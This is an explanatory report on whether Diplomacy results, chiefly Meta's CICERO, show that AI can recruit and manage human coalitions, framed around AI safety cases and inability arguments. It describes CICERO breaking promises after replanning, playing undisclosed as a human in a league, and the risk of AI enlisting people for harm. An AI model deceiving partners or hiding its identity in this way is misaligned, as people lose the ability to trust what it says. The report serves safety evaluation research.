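# Diplomacy and Negotiation Games as Evidence That AI Can Manage Coalitions

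## Diplomacy, coalition management and the question of transfer

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan B. Calhamer designed it in 1954, and it went on sale in 1959. It has armies, fleets and a map like other war games, but players spend much of their time talking. Before every turn they bargain over who will help whom, and a player who can't get help will struggle to survive.

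A team at Meta built the artificial intelligence (AI) system CICERO, described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), to negotiate with people in ordinary language while planning its moves in the game. Since 2025, general-purpose language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, have played Diplomacy against one another. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) argues for using the game as a test because many benchmarks measure one skill at a time, whereas a Diplomacy player has to form alliances, bargain, anticipate betrayal and plan several moves ahead in the same game.

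Play of this kind has since become evidence on the AI safety question of whether an AI system could gather and direct a group of people. This ability, coalition management, consists of recruiting partners, agreeing on a joint plan, getting each partner to carry it out, and keeping or ending the alliance as interests change.

### The rules

Each player runs one of seven Great Powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The players assign the countries at random, but after that the game has no dice or other element of luck.

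The map divides Europe and its waters into provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. A power keeps one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre it controls. Every power begins with three centres except Russia, which begins with four. The other 12 centres start with no owner, and once they are taken, a power can grow only by taking a centre from another power. The first player to control 18 centres wins. Before that happens, the surviving players can agree to a draw, which they share equally regardless of how many centres each holds.

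A game year has a spring turn and an autumn turn, and both open with negotiation. The rulebook, Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of The Game of International Intrigue* (2008), allows half an hour before the first turn and 15 minutes before each later one. Players usually talk in twos and threes, going to another room if they want privacy. They can trade information, make threats, spread rumours about a third player or sign a treaty, but nothing they say or sign is binding. When negotiation ends, each player secretly writes an order for each unit. The players then reveal their orders at the same time and work out the results.

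A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring province, or support another unit. A fleet at sea can also carry an army across the water. A supporting unit stays where it is for the turn and adds its strength to another unit's move or defence. Support makes allies valuable because all units are equally strong, only one can stand in a province at a time, and a player's unit can support another player's.

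### An attack on Munich

Suppose a French army is in Burgundy, a German army is in Munich, and an Italian army is in Tyrolia. Burgundy and Tyrolia both border Munich, which France wants because it is a supply centre. If the French army tries to move there alone and the German army holds, the move fails because the strengths are equal, at 1 against 1. If the Italian army supports the move, France wins by 2 against 1 and enters Munich, and the German army has to retreat to a free neighbouring province or leave the board. If the French army is still in Munich after the autumn turn, France takes the supply centre from Germany.

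Suppose France has asked for that support and Italy has agreed. Whether France gets it depends on Italy's written orders, which the French player cannot see.

| What Italy orders its army in Tyrolia to do | French attack | German defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the French move to Munich | 2 | 1 | France takes Munich |
| Hold in Tyrolia | 1 | 1 | Nothing moves |
| Support the German army in Munich | 1 | 2 | Nothing moves |
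| Move to Munich itself | 1 (and a separate Italian attack of 1) | 1 | Nothing moves |

An Italian player who means to keep the promise and one who does not can use exactly the same words in the negotiation. France finds out which it is facing when the players read out their orders, and by then its own order is fixed. The rules do not penalize breaking the promise. Wizards of the Coast gives a smaller case in its worked examples. The Russian player tells Germany that his army will leave Prussia but orders it to stay, which blocks both the German army that was going to move in and the fleet that was to follow it.

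Plans also fail without treachery. A support order has to name the exact move the other unit makes, so if an Italian army in Tyrolia supports a French move to Munich and France sends its army to the Ruhr instead, the support is void. An Austrian attack on Tyrolia from Vienna would also cut the support, even if the attack failed. A German attack from Munich would cut it only if it drove the Italian army out. So France may need an understanding with Austria as well, or at least some reason to think Austria will be busy elsewhere.

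France could sometimes do without Italy, because a second French army in the Ruhr would supply the same extra strength. But a power starts with only three or four of the 22 units on the board, and a unit committed to one front can't be used on another. Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules*, a short guide for new players, likewise states that nobody begins the game with the means to eliminate another player. Germany can also look for allies, and a defender with one supporter will hold off an attacker who also has one.

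### With messages and without

In full-press Diplomacy, players negotiate freely through messages, which they call "press". No-press Diplomacy has the same board and orders but, as Paquette describes it in *No Press Diplomacy*, no dedicated channel of communication between players.

A player in the silent game still needs allies and has to signal through moves. One way is to support another power's unit, which a player can do whether or not its owner agrees. If an Italian army supports a French attack, France learns something about Italy's intentions. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) call this implicit coordination in *DipLLM*, a study of a language model trained for the no-press game. They put the number of possible combinations of orders in a turn at between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴, so the game is large even without conversation.

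The difference between no-press and full-press play matters for a study of coalition management. A strong no-press player has shown that it can read the board and fit its moves to other players', but not that it can persuade anyone. A strong full-press player may have won through its talk, its moves, or both, and the final score alone is not enough to tell which.

Full-press rules also vary somewhat. In face-to-face play, any group can meet and any player can make a public announcement. Meta's *AI GAMEPLAY*, a page introducing the game for CICERO's audience, describes private conversations between two players at a time. In the version that Duffy and colleagues built for language models, all players send their messages simultaneously, either to everyone or to any selection of the others. Every's *AI Diplomacy*, an online contest between models, caps each player at five messages per negotiation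 phase, which is enough to propose an attack on Munich but leaves less room for gradually calming a suspicious ally.

### Five tasks

Coalition management involves choosing partners, persuading them, coordinating their actions, keeping them committed, and ending the alliance or surviving its end. Full-press Diplomacy exercises all five, though some more than others.

France must first choose an ally, because not every player is useful. To attack Munich, it needs a player with an army on Munich's border and a reason to want Germany smaller. Italy qualifies, but so might Austria with an army in Bohemia, or Russia with one in Silesia, and a good ally this year can be a dangerous neighbour in three years. However, France has at most six candidates to consider, knows who they are, and can see all their forces.

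France then has to persuade Italy, which gains no centre by helping and gives up its army's own move for the turn. France might offer to support a later Italian attack, argue that Germany is about to turn south, or pass on what Germany has been saying about Italy in private. The game shows clearly whether the Italian player wrote the support order, but less clearly why. Italy may have wanted Germany weakened all along and would have sent the support after one line of text, or without any message at all.

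Diplomacy requires very strict coordination. Partners have to name the same provinces and act in the same turn, and they cannot consult while writing their orders. A vague agreement to "work together against Germany" has no effect on the board until the partners turn it into two matching orders. Coordination is also the easiest task to check from a record of the game, because a reader can compare the messages with the orders.

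Keeping a partner committed is harder, and the rules provide almost no tools for it. If Italy helps France in spring and France is to repay the favour in autumn, Italy has only France's word for half a year of game time and no way to enforce it. The two keep cooperating because each expects to need the other again and because the remaining players are watching. Renegade Game Studios therefore advises beginners that lying is part of the game, but that a player who lies all the time will end up with no willing allies.

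The alliance must also be able to end. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is another's loss, yet players have to build coalitions to make progress. Two allies cannot both reach 18 of the 34 centres. They can settle for a shared draw, but if either wants to win outright, one will have to turn on the other at some point, and both know it. A player therefore has to judge when an ally has more to gain from attacking than from helping, keep enough units at home to defend against an attack, and perhaps have the next partner lined up. France's capture of Munich is itself a step towards such a break, because Italy now has a larger France to worry about.

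The list is shorter in the no-press game. Coordination remains in full, and players still choose partners and stay loyal or defect, but they do all of this through their orders. Persuasion is limited to moves that can change another player's mind.

### Why the skill matters for AI safety

Even if tests show that a language model cannot break into a protected computer network, or cannot carry out some essential step in making a weapon, it might still bring about the harm by getting people with the skill to act for it, or by dividing the work among several people. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) allows for this possibility. It counts a catastrophe as caused by AI whether it comes from human misuse, from systems acting on their own or from a combination, and it mentions systems that might autonomously collaborate with bad actors to develop weapons of mass destruction.

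An argument that a model is incapable of some harm must therefore cover whether the model can lead people, as well as whether it has the technical skill. Tests of technical skill are much easier to find than tests of leadership. Clymer and colleagues list three sample tests, and the closest to dealing with people is a test of whether a system can set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. A model could pass that test without persuading anybody. Games such as Diplomacy are among the few places where researchers have measured the component skills of leading a group, so their results matter more than board game results normally would.

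Three terms from the safety literature are needed to say what that weight might be.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides it into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the practice entered British nuclear regulation in 1965. They complain that AI safety cases are mostly used to defend a finished model at release, while other industries maintain the case from first design to retirement.

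An inability argument is a claim within a safety case that the system could not cause a given harm even if it tried and had no safeguards in its way. It differs from arguments that the safeguards will hold or that the system could cause the harm but reliably will not. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) regard it as the simplest and best understood of the three.

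Transfer means that a skill shown in one setting carries over to another. Safety arguments depend on it whenever they use a test in place of the real task. Goemans and colleagues call this step substitution. A developer replaces the claim "the model is bad at finding security flaws" with "the model fails this set of exercises in finding security flaws", which is sound only if the exercises and test conditions are representative of the real task. For Diplomacy, the assumption would be that persuading Italy's player to support an attack on Munich draws on the same ability as persuading a stranger, over weeks or months, to help with something that could get them fired or imprisoned.

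## How CICERO planned moves and wrote messages

CICERO had two main parts, a planner that chose moves and a language model that wrote messages. The planner gave the language model an intent, which was a set of planned moves for CICERO and for the player it was writing to. The language model wrote a message to fit that intent, so it did not have to work out which moves were legal or wise. Meta's *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* gives most of the numbers in a long supplement.

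### One turn from board to orders

Suppose CICERO is playing France in the Munich position and would benefit from Italy's support. The system first reads the board, the recent orders and its conversations with the other six players. An imitation model, trained on recorded games to predict what people do next, uses these to make a first guess at everyone's orders. If Italy has been friendly, the guess for Italy takes that into account.

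Players have too many possible orders for CICERO to examine them all. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an average of 26 valid orders per unit, so a player with five units has nearly 12 million combinations. CICERO kept 35 combinations for each player. It drew candidates from the imitation model and from a second model that had improved through practice games, so that strong but unusual plans could be included. The planner then refines the predictions and picks one combination for France, which in this example includes the move from Burgundy to Munich.

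CICERO next forms an intent, which combines the orders it plans to play this turn with a set of orders for Italy. It takes the sets of orders that Italy might plausibly give and picks the one with the highest expected value for France. To count as plausible, a set must be at least a tenth as likely as Italy's most likely set, both in the planner's prediction and in a model of what people would propose at that point in a conversation. If supporting the attack on Munich passes, it goes into the intent, and the language model drafts a request for it. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022), the public announcement, gives a similar example in which the plan has England supporting a French move. The resulting message might be "Hi England! Are you willing to support me into Burgundy this turn?"

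The language model writes several drafts, filters remove some of them, and CICERO sends one of the rest. Another model determines whether CICERO writes to a given player. The team added rules to make CICERO send more messages than it would have with that model alone, because the top 5% of human players sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average.

CICERO replans after every message it sends or receives. In one example from the paper, CICERO is playing France and has asked England to call off a fight. If England agrees, the planner estimates an 85% chance that England's fleet will leave the English Channel, and France withdraws its own fleet. If England answers that it can't trust France, the planner estimates a chance of about 90% that England will attack, and France attacks first. If England agrees on condition that French armies leave Kiel and Holland, France withdraws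 its fleet but keeps the armies where they are, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

When the negotiation period ends, CICERO submits whichever plan it computed last.

### The planner

The planner is an algorithm named piKL. It predicts each player's policy, which is a list of the actions the player might take with a probability for each. (An action here is a full set of orders for all of a player's units.) It assumes that people try to do well but mostly play the way people usually play, and it combines the two assumptions in one formula:

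policy(a) ∝ human-policy(a) × exp(value(a)/λ)

- a is one possible action.
- human-policy(a) is the probability that the imitation model gives to that action, in view of the board and the conversation.
- value(a) is the player's expected final score if it takes the action and the others follow their predicted policies. The seven scores add up to 1, so an average player gets about 0.143.
- exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.
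- λ (lambda) sets how closely the prediction stays to the human policy.
- ∝ means "is proportional to". After working out the right-hand side for every action, the planner divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Take Italy's choice in the Munich position and suppose it has only two options, to support France or to attack Austria at Trieste. Italy has been agreeing with France, so the imitation model puts 80% on support. But the attack is worth slightly more to Italy, 0.17 against 0.15. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

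| | Support France | Attack Trieste |
|---|---|---|
| Human policy | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Value to Italy | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Predicted policy at λ = 0.3 | 79% | 21% |
| Predicted policy at λ = 0.01 | 35% | 65% |

At the large λ, the formula gives 0.8 × exp(0.5), or 1.32, for support and 0.2 × exp(0.567), or 0.35, for the attack. Support's share of the total is 79%, so the prediction has barely moved from the human policy. At the small λ, the formula gives 0.8 × exp(15) for support and 0.2 × exp(17) for the attack. The second is nearly twice the first, so the planner now predicts that Italy will attack Trieste. λ is the gain in value that multiplies the odds of an action by e. A gain of 0.02 is small next to a λ of 0.3, but it is twice a λ of 0.01, so at the small λ it multiplies the odds of an attack by about 7.4.

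A given Italian player might stick to what the conversation implied or might take any gain on offer. So in each round of calculation the planner drew λ at random from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, and the final prediction allowed for both possibilities. Bakhtin and colleagues had introduced this method in Diplodocus, a system for the no-press game, and interpreted each λ as a type of player. CICERO's team also raised λ in positions whose value was very uncertain, and made it ten times larger on the first turn so that openings would be as varied as human ones.

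The value of Italy's attack depends on what France and Austria do, and their best actions depend on Italy, so the planner applies the formula repeatedly, each time against the latest predictions for the other players, and averages the results. Each player maximises its expected value minus a penalty, which is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its policy and the human one (a measure of how far the first set of probabilities departs from the second). Repetition moves the policies towards an equilibrium, where no player could increase this penalised value by changing only its own policy.

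If France and Italy have secretly agreed to attack Munich, a calculation that included all seven players at once would let Germany respond to a plan it hasn't heard about. To avoid this, CICERO ran the calculation separately with each of the other six players, for 256 rounds each, using only its own conversation with that player. Germany and Austria might also have been coordinating in messages CICERO couldn't see, so it then sampled 1,000 combinations of the others' actions and gave more weight to those that fitted together.

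CICERO chose its own orders by a slightly different rule, taking the action a with the highest value(a) + λ × log(human-policy(a)), where log is the natural logarithm and λ was 0.003. Because λ was so low, the conversation influenced CICERO's predictions of other players' actions much more than its choice of its own orders.

### Why self-play fails with human partners

The systems that mastered chess and Go learned largely by playing enormous numbers of games against copies of themselves, a method called self-play. In a balanced game between two players with directly opposed interests, self-play can in principle find a strategy that no opponent, human or machine, beats on average.

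Shared conventions matter a lot once players need each other's help. Many conventions for cooperating would work, and copies of one system can settle on any of them, including ones that no person uses. Language is the clearest example. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that a system that developed its own way of communicating from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English.

The problem appears even without messages. Bakhtin and colleagues ran 200 no-press games, each with one AI agent and six people who didn't know which player was the agent. The agent DORA, which learned entirely by self-play and was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, averaged 13% of the score over 50 games, slightly less than an even share. A version of Diplodocus that stayed close to human play during training averaged 27% over 50 games. The standard errors were 3 and 4 percentage points respectively,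 so luck is unlikely to explain the gap, but the results don't establish that Diplodocus was better than the best people.

DORA and Diplodocus also used different search methods, which might explain some of the gap. In a separate comparison, Bakhtin and colleagues gave agents the same search method and varied only the training. Agents trained without an anchor to human play still did far worse against human-like opponents, and their moves became less human as training went on. One of them had started from a model of human play, so starting there did not prevent the drift.

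CICERO's team still needed some self-play, because the planner needs a value for every position and the human records contained only about 100,000 final results to learn from. They used piKL during self-play to keep the games close to human behaviour. These games had no messages, since simulating the conversations would have taken too much computing. Instead, the team trained a model on the joint moves of all seven players in human games, which already reflect the agreements people made. When they replaced the value estimates from self-play with ones learned from human games alone, CICERO's average score against six imitation agents dropped from 32.0% to 25.8%.

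Pure imitation also fails in a way that matters more for a negotiator, because other players can manipulate the agent with false messages. In one position from the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the imitation model gave a 94% probability that England would send an army to Norway. Then Russia thanked England for agreeing to send it to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave Belgium an 85% probability. In human games such thanks nearly always follow a real agreement, and the model had learned to treat the thanks as a reason for the move. CICERO's planner helped defend against this by also estimating the move's value to England, so a bad enough move would become unlikely whatever Russia wrote. CICERO had no separate lie detector for incoming messages during play.

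### Training a model to write about a plan

The language model had 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was first trained on internet text. The team then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on 40,408 games from the website webDiplomacy that contained about 12.9 million messages between players. The full dataset had 125,261 games, many without messages. The model learned to predict each message from the earlier conversation, the board, the recent orders and the sender's skill rating. During play, the team set the rating to the highest of five levels so that the model would imitate better players.

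For the model to learn to follow a plan, its training data also needed an intent for every message, but players don't record their plans when they write. The orders that the sender and recipient later submitted are an unreliable substitute, because the sender may have been lying or may have changed plans after a later message. A model trained on such examples would learn that messages have little to do with moves.

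The team instead trained a model to label each message by predicting the orders that the two players would give if the conversation stopped there. To reduce the influence of lies, they removed the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive from this model's training data. They identified these turns by estimating how likely a player was to start the next turn with something like "you lied to me last turn". When labelling a message, they also added an invented line from each player after it, "I've entered those orders", which made the model more likely to treat the proposal as accepted.

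These steps raised the share of labels that matched the message from 77% to 97% in a test on 194 hand-labelled messages. So if England offered to support a French move into Holland, the label would nearly always include that support, even if England later ordered something else.

Two expert players, both members of the team, rated unfiltered messages in 126 situations without knowing which version of the model had written them.

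| What the model received | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

The intent made the most difference to how well messages fitted the plan. About one message in 14 still did not fit the plan, and one in eight contradicted the state of the board. A player who makes that many mistakes in a long negotiation will start to lose allies, so the team filtered the model's messages before other players saw them.

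### Filtering the drafts

The largest filter screened for nonsense. The team made millions of faulty messages by corrupting real ones, for instance by changing Paris to Picardy or having weaker models rewrite parts of them. Some sets focused on wrong numbers or misplaced negatives. The team then trained 16 classifiers to tell the faulty messages from the real ones, and CICERO dropped a draft if any classifier gave it a high enough probability of being faulty. Among 362 messages that experts had marked, the filter caught 83% of the nonsense. In the league games it blocked 53% of all drafts, so the messages people received were more fluent than CICERO's drafts overall.

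A second filter was meant to remove drafts that contradicted the plan. It used a model that predicts moves from conversation to check whether a draft made CICERO's planned orders seem less likely. If CICERO, playing France, planned to attack Munich and a draft to Italy made that attack seem less likely, the filter removed the draft. The team estimated that the filter caught 65% of contradictions and also removed 24% of other messages. The estimate is rough because it came from only 20 contradictory messages.

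The third filter was meant to stop CICERO from sending messages that would harm its own position. A message that follows the plan can still be a blunder, for example if it tells Germany that an attack on Munich is coming. For each of eight drafts, the planner estimated how the recipient would respond and what CICERO's planned orders would then be worth. If the drafts differed enough in value, CICERO discarded the worst three and picked at random from the rest. The team set the threshold so that this would happen about 15% of the time. In a blind comparison, when experts had a preference, they favoured the messages that passed over those that failed 62% of the time.

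Simpler rules blocked insults, exact repeats, strings of very short messages and remarks about things outside the game. The model had learned from its human examples to mention time zones, the internet and previous games, even though it had no information about them.

Mistakes still got through. In a test game, CICERO, playing Austria, asked Italy to move an army to Venice, then wrote that it was "not a fan" of the move. The Italian player pointed out that CICERO had suggested it.

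### What "honest" meant

CICERO based its messages on the orders it actually planned to play. The team thought this "maximizes Cicero's honesty" and also helps coordination, because a partner who hears the real plan can fit their own moves to it. The design had no step in which CICERO planned one move and deliberately described another. But honesty in this sense only means that a message matches the plan at the time of writing, and a human ally would usually expect more than that.

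CICERO's plan could change after it had told another player about it. Suppose CICERO is now playing Italy, plans to support France into Munich, and tells France so. Two minutes later, Austria writes that its army is leaving Trieste. The planner runs again and produces the values in the table above, 0.15 for support and 0.17 for an attack on Trieste. CICERO's rule for its own orders gives about 0.149 for support and 0.165 for the attack, so CICERO attacks and France's move on Munich fails. CICERO has broken its promise to France, although its message was true when it sent it.

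The formula also gave the earlier promise little weight. With the human policy at 80% for support and λ at its basic value of 0.003, any gain above roughly 0.004 was enough to change the orders. Even if the imitation model had been 99% sure that a person in Italy's place would keep the promise, a gain of about 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points of the final score, would have outweighed it. Consistency with the conversation mainly affected the choice between plans of nearly equal value.

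Nothing required CICERO to warn France, either. The model that decided whether to write to a player didn't take the current plan as an input, so a late change of plan did not in itself prompt a message. If CICERO did write, the value filter might remove a draft that revealed the new plan. In fast games, a separate machine handled each conversation and did not start over when a third player wrote, so a message to France could also be based on a slightly outdated plan.

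CICERO's planner chose moves only for the current turn, and the imitation model filled in the rest of the intent with moves that a person might make next. A promise about a later turn, such as an offer to repay a favour in the autumn, therefore reflected what human players tend to do in that position, and the system kept no commitment to carry it out. For the recipient's part of the intent, CICERO chose the move it preferred from those the recipient might plausibly make, which was not necessarily the recipient's best move.

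This design was much more honest than one that searched for the most useful lie, and it shows that a system can negotiate in Diplomacy without such a search. The design alone doesn't show how honest CICERO was in practice, because that depends on how often its plan changed after a promise and what it then told its partner.

### What was specific to Diplomacy

Meta AI acknowledged that CICERO could play only Diplomacy, but presented its methods as useful more widely. Both claims are fair. Much of the system had no use outside the game. Its language model was trained on tens of thousands of Diplomacy games, its value estimates predicted a Diplomacy score, and its filters checked for errors about provinces and armies. The intents could consist of moves because nearly every useful agreement in the game can be expressed as orders a few letters long. The search worked because the rules define every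 legal order and a computer can calculate the exact result of all seven players' orders.

CICERO's planning principle, search that stays close to a model of human play, also works in other games. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) introduced piKL and tested this principle in several of them. In chess and Go, the search predicted human moves better than imitation alone and won more than 85% of games against the imitation model. It also worked in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Steering a language model with a separate plan and checking its drafts before sending them don't depend on Diplomacy either. But building a CICERO to organise a strike or run a company would require a substitute for the list of legal orders, a way to score outcomes, and a large archive of conversations that also records what the participants did next.

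The design also covered the five tasks of coalition management unevenly. It was strongest on coordination, since every intent paired CICERO's orders with a partner's. How well it chose and persuaded partners depended on whether the planner found a useful joint move and the language model proposed it well. It had very little to help it keep a partner committed. The team notes that CICERO considered only how messages would affect moves in the current turn, not how they might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Its intents also gave it no direct control over when to ask a question, explain a reason or reveal information, all of which human players use to hold an alliance together. General-purpose language models that play without special training can plan what to say without this restriction, but they lack CICERO's planner to check whether a plan is good.

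## CICERO's games against people and what its talk contributed

From August to October 2022, CICERO played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know that one of the players was a machine. It averaged 25.8% of the score, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* reports that it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The result is strong, but it does not show how much of CICERO's success came from its messages and how much from its moves.

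### The league

The games took place on webDiplomacy. Players were anonymous to one another and had only five minutes for each round of negotiation. A game ended after the 1908 game year unless somebody won earlier, so it had at most 16 rounds.

The league did not split draws equally. A player who reached 18 supply centres took the whole score, and otherwise each player's share depended on the square of its number of centres:

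score = (own centres)² / (sum of all seven players' squared centres)

Suppose a game ends with France on 12 centres, Turkey on 8, England on 6, Russia on 5 and Italy on 3. The squares of these numbers add up to 278, so France scores 144/278, or 52%, while Turkey scores 23% and Italy 3%. France has four times as many centres as Italy but 16 times the score. Under this rule, a player who is ahead gains a lot by taking a few more centres, including an ally's. Everyone also knows that the game will end after 1908, so nobody can punish a promise broken that autumn.

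CICERO's average score was about 1.8 times an equal share, which is 14.3% in a seven-player game. The better-known claim that it more than doubled the human average is also true, but it slightly overstates CICERO's advantage. Scores in a game add up to 100%, so CICERO's high score lowered the average for the other six players to 12.4%.

*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) lists CICERO tenth out of 83 participants by score. Six of the nine people above it had played a single game. CICERO came fourth among the 46 participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five, behind a person who averaged 35% over 11 games. Of the 83 participants, 37 played only once and 14 averaged zero. CICERO was clearly better than the typical league player, but its 40 games are too few to rank it precisely among the best.

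### Whether anyone suspected a machine

*Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)*, a summary posted the day Meta announced CICERO, claims that the other players in every game were convinced it was human. Gizmodo's headline, *Meta's 'Cicero' AI Trounced Humans at Diplomacy Without Revealing Its True Identity*, claims only that CICERO didn't disclose what it was.

Meta's paper supports only the narrower claim. No in-game message indicated that a player thought they were facing an AI, but one person said in a post-game chat that one of CICERO's accounts might be a bot. The suspicion did not spread to the rest of the league. Other players may have had doubts and kept quiet, since a Diplomacy player who spots a bot has good reason not to announce it.

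According to the supplement, Meta did not tell players about the bot because it wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as a person and expected players who knew to treat it differently. In Meta's earlier no-press games, several people said they had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it. The website did tell its users in general terms that it took part in AI research. After the experiment, Meta informed all the participants and asked for their consent before publishing their conversations.

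CICERO therefore earned its league score while its partners mostly thought it was a person. An AI system that had to identify itself as one might have had more trouble finding allies.

### How far good moves go

A program can beat most people at Diplomacy without talking to them, at least in no-press games, where nobody can talk. *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)* reports that SearchBot, an earlier no-press agent that improved on a model of human play by searching for better moves, ranked in the top 2% of players on webDiplomacy. In the 200 no-press games that Bakhtin and colleagues ran, two versions of Diplodocus each had a higher average score than any person who played more than two games. One of them averaged 27%, about the same as CICERO's average in games with conversation.

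The two averages don't show that CICERO's messages were useless, because they come from different games against different opponents. Silence is no disadvantage in a no-press game, but in a full-press game the other six players can make deals with one another while a silent player can't. Meta's team tested this in simulation by placing one agent among six imitation agents, which copied the way people talk and move.

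| Agent playing against six imitation agents | Average score |
|---|---|
| CICERO | 32.0% |
| CICERO, sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% |
| CICERO, without intents or message filters | 35.5% |
| CICERO, sending no messages | 13.7% |
| Diplodocus, which neither sends nor reads messages | 11.3% |

Talking helped a lot in these games, but the content of CICERO's messages hardly mattered. CICERO did slightly better without the intents and filters that made its messages more sensible, because it could then send more of them. The imitation agents had learned from human games that players who exchange many friendly messages tend to be on good terms, so sending many messages was enough to win them over. But against six copies of CICERO, sending four times as many messages raised the score only from 14.3% to 15.7%.

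The value of talk therefore depends on who is listening, and neither kind of simulated listener is a good substitute for a person. The league had no silent version of CICERO, so nobody can say how many of the 25.8 points came from its messages.

The closest evidence from the league concerns support orders. For each turn, the team compared the orders CICERO submitted with those CICERO would have given before that turn's conversation began. The team also worked out what Diplodocus would have ordered in the same positions. It then counted coordinated support moves, in which one player supported another's move, CICERO gave or received the support, and the supported move took place.

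| Source of the orders | Coordinated support moves per game |
|---|---|
| Diplodocus, ignoring all messages | 1.6 |
| CICERO, before the turn's conversation | 2.1 |
| CICERO, after the conversation | 2.6 |
| The people in the same games | 3.5 |

Conversation added about one coordinated support every two games. Its full effect was somewhat larger, because CICERO's orders at the start of a turn already reflected earlier conversations, and one support can decide who gets a centre, as in the attack on Munich. But CICERO scored twice as much as the people in these games even though they coordinated with others more often than it did, so its advantage must have come largely from choosing better moves.

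CICERO exchanged no messages when it trained by playing against itself, and its language model only learned to imitate what people write. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, includes natural-language negotiation in what reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) can master. If that refers to CICERO, it overstates what reinforcement learning achieved.

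### Games in which people knew about the bot

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured CICERO's persuasion directly by recording what players meant to do before anyone spoke. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Meta's released version of CICERO in the other seats. They recruited the people from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Negotiations lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in the league, and the human players knew in advance that they would face a machine.

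CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games even if every seat had the same chance of winning. The results by country are more informative. As each of the seven countries, CICERO finished with more centres on average than people did, with the gap ranging from 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy to 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria.

To measure persuasion, the researchers needed three records for each turn: the players' planned orders, the moves they proposed or promised in their messages, and their final orders. People entered their planned orders before the negotiation, and for CICERO the researchers used the intents it had computed. A language-processing program extracted the proposed and promised moves from the messages.

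Suppose Italy's player plans to hold in Tyrolia, but France asks for support into Munich and Italy orders it. The method counts this as successful persuasion because Italy adopted a suggestion not in its original plan. If Italy had already planned the support, France's request would not count as persuasion. If Italy promised the support and then held, the method would record a broken commitment, whether Italy had lied, changed its mind or made a mistake.

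| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages containing a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to CICERO | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| CICERO to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People and CICERO both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but people's attempts on other people succeeded about twice as often as CICERO's. CICERO sent nearly 7,000 messages to people over the 24 games, so even at its lower success rate it must have changed a person's orders roughly 60 times.

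The comparison has a serious confound, though, because players who suspected they were talking to a machine may have resisted its proposals for that reason alone. They judged 14.4% of CICERO's messages to be lies, against 7.1% of messages from other people. The 10.9% therefore reflects both CICERO's skill and people's distrust of bots, and CICERO may have been more persuasive in the league, where few if any players suspected a bot. The method also looked back only one message at a time, so it would miss gradual persuasion.

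The figures for broken commitments are even less reliable. When experts checked a sample, only about half of the commitments the program had flagged as broken really were broken. In one case, Italy said it would retreat from Serbia to Budapest if another unit drove it out, and the program recorded a promise to move to Serbia. The program also could not recognise a false promise of alliance that named no move. CICERO probably broke fewer specific promises than people did, but the table does not show how many fewer.

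Players marked 273 of their own messages to CICERO as lies, about 5% of the total, and 45 of their messages to other people, about 2%. They were therefore less honest with CICERO than with one another. They also recognised only five of the 45 lies that came from people, so their impression that CICERO lied more than people did is not good evidence that it did.

CICERO's incoherence may explain the impression better, since a partner that contradicts itself is hard to plan with even if it is sincere. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), an article from his engineering school, USC Viterbi, "If you pay attention to what it's saying over the game, it's garbage." In the players' survey responses, 52% disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, compared with 31% for other players.

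Players also got better at recognising CICERO during a game. Wongkamjan and colleagues report an F-score, which combines the share of bots that players found with the share of their accusations that were right, with a maximum of 1. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. The final score alone is weak evidence of skill, because about four of a person's six opponents were copies of CICERO, and accusing all six would also have scored about 0.8. But the rise suggests that players learned something from CICERO's play or its messages.

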